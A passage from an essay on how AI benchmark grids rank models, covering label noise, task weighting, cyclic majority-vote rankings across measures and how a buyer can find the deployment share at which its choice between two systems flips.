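Some benchmarks instead rank models by how often they beat other models, so adding weak models can change the order of the best ones. A grid can avoid this problem by averaging scores. Across 11 benchmarks that rank models by wins, the correlation with diversity was lower, at 0.61.

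The first problem does apply to the grid. In the earlier invented example, system A scores 0.92 on short answers and 0.50 on long ones, while B scores 0.88 and 0.70. With equal weights, B leads by 0.79 to 0.71. If 90% of the labels for long answers are replaced with random ones that no system can match, the scores on long answers fall to 0.05 for A and 0.07 for B, and A leads overall by 0.485 to 0.475. B is still better at long answers, but its lead there is now too small to offset A's lead on short ones.

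Publishing the results for each cell largely answers the objection, because this kind of noise does not change the ranking within a cell. It also shows what causes the instability. Adding noise to a task has the same effect on the overall ranking as giving the task less weight, and a company can justify its weights by basing them on the mix of tasks in its deployment. If the company comes to need long answers less often, the ranking of A and B should change. A benchmark whose tasks all ranked the models the same way would be more stable, but it could not have shown that B is better at long answers.

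The answer has limits. In a real cell of 200 questions, random labels shrink the gap between two models until chance can easily reverse it. A cell also mixes easy and hard questions, or ordinary questions and ones with false premises, so the same dispute about weights can arise inside it. Unlike the noise that Zhang and Hardt studied, changes to the tolerance or the judge can reorder models within a cell. With 20 cells, there is also about a 64% chance that two equally good models will differ significantly in at least one at the usual 5% level, assuming the cells are independent.

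Reporting several measures per cell causes a similar difficulty. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined HELM MMLU, an exam benchmark that records speed and answer length as well as accuracy. In 51 of its 57 subjects, they found three models and three measures for which majority voting across the measures ranks the models in a circle, with the first beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first. They also found conditions that rule out such circles, one of which held in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested. A grid that reports accuracy, the no-degradation rate and order robustness could have the same problem if it ranked models by majority vote across these measures, so it should keep them separate.

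A buyer still has to choose one system. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers ways to combine task results according to a user's preferences, but a buyer may not know its deployment mix precisely enough to rely on a single ranking. It could instead calculate the mix at which its choice would change. For A and B, the choice changes when long answers make up one-sixth of use. A buyer that expects a share between 40% and 60% can choose B without knowing the exact figure, but one that expects between 10% and 25% should first count how many of its customers' questions need long answers.
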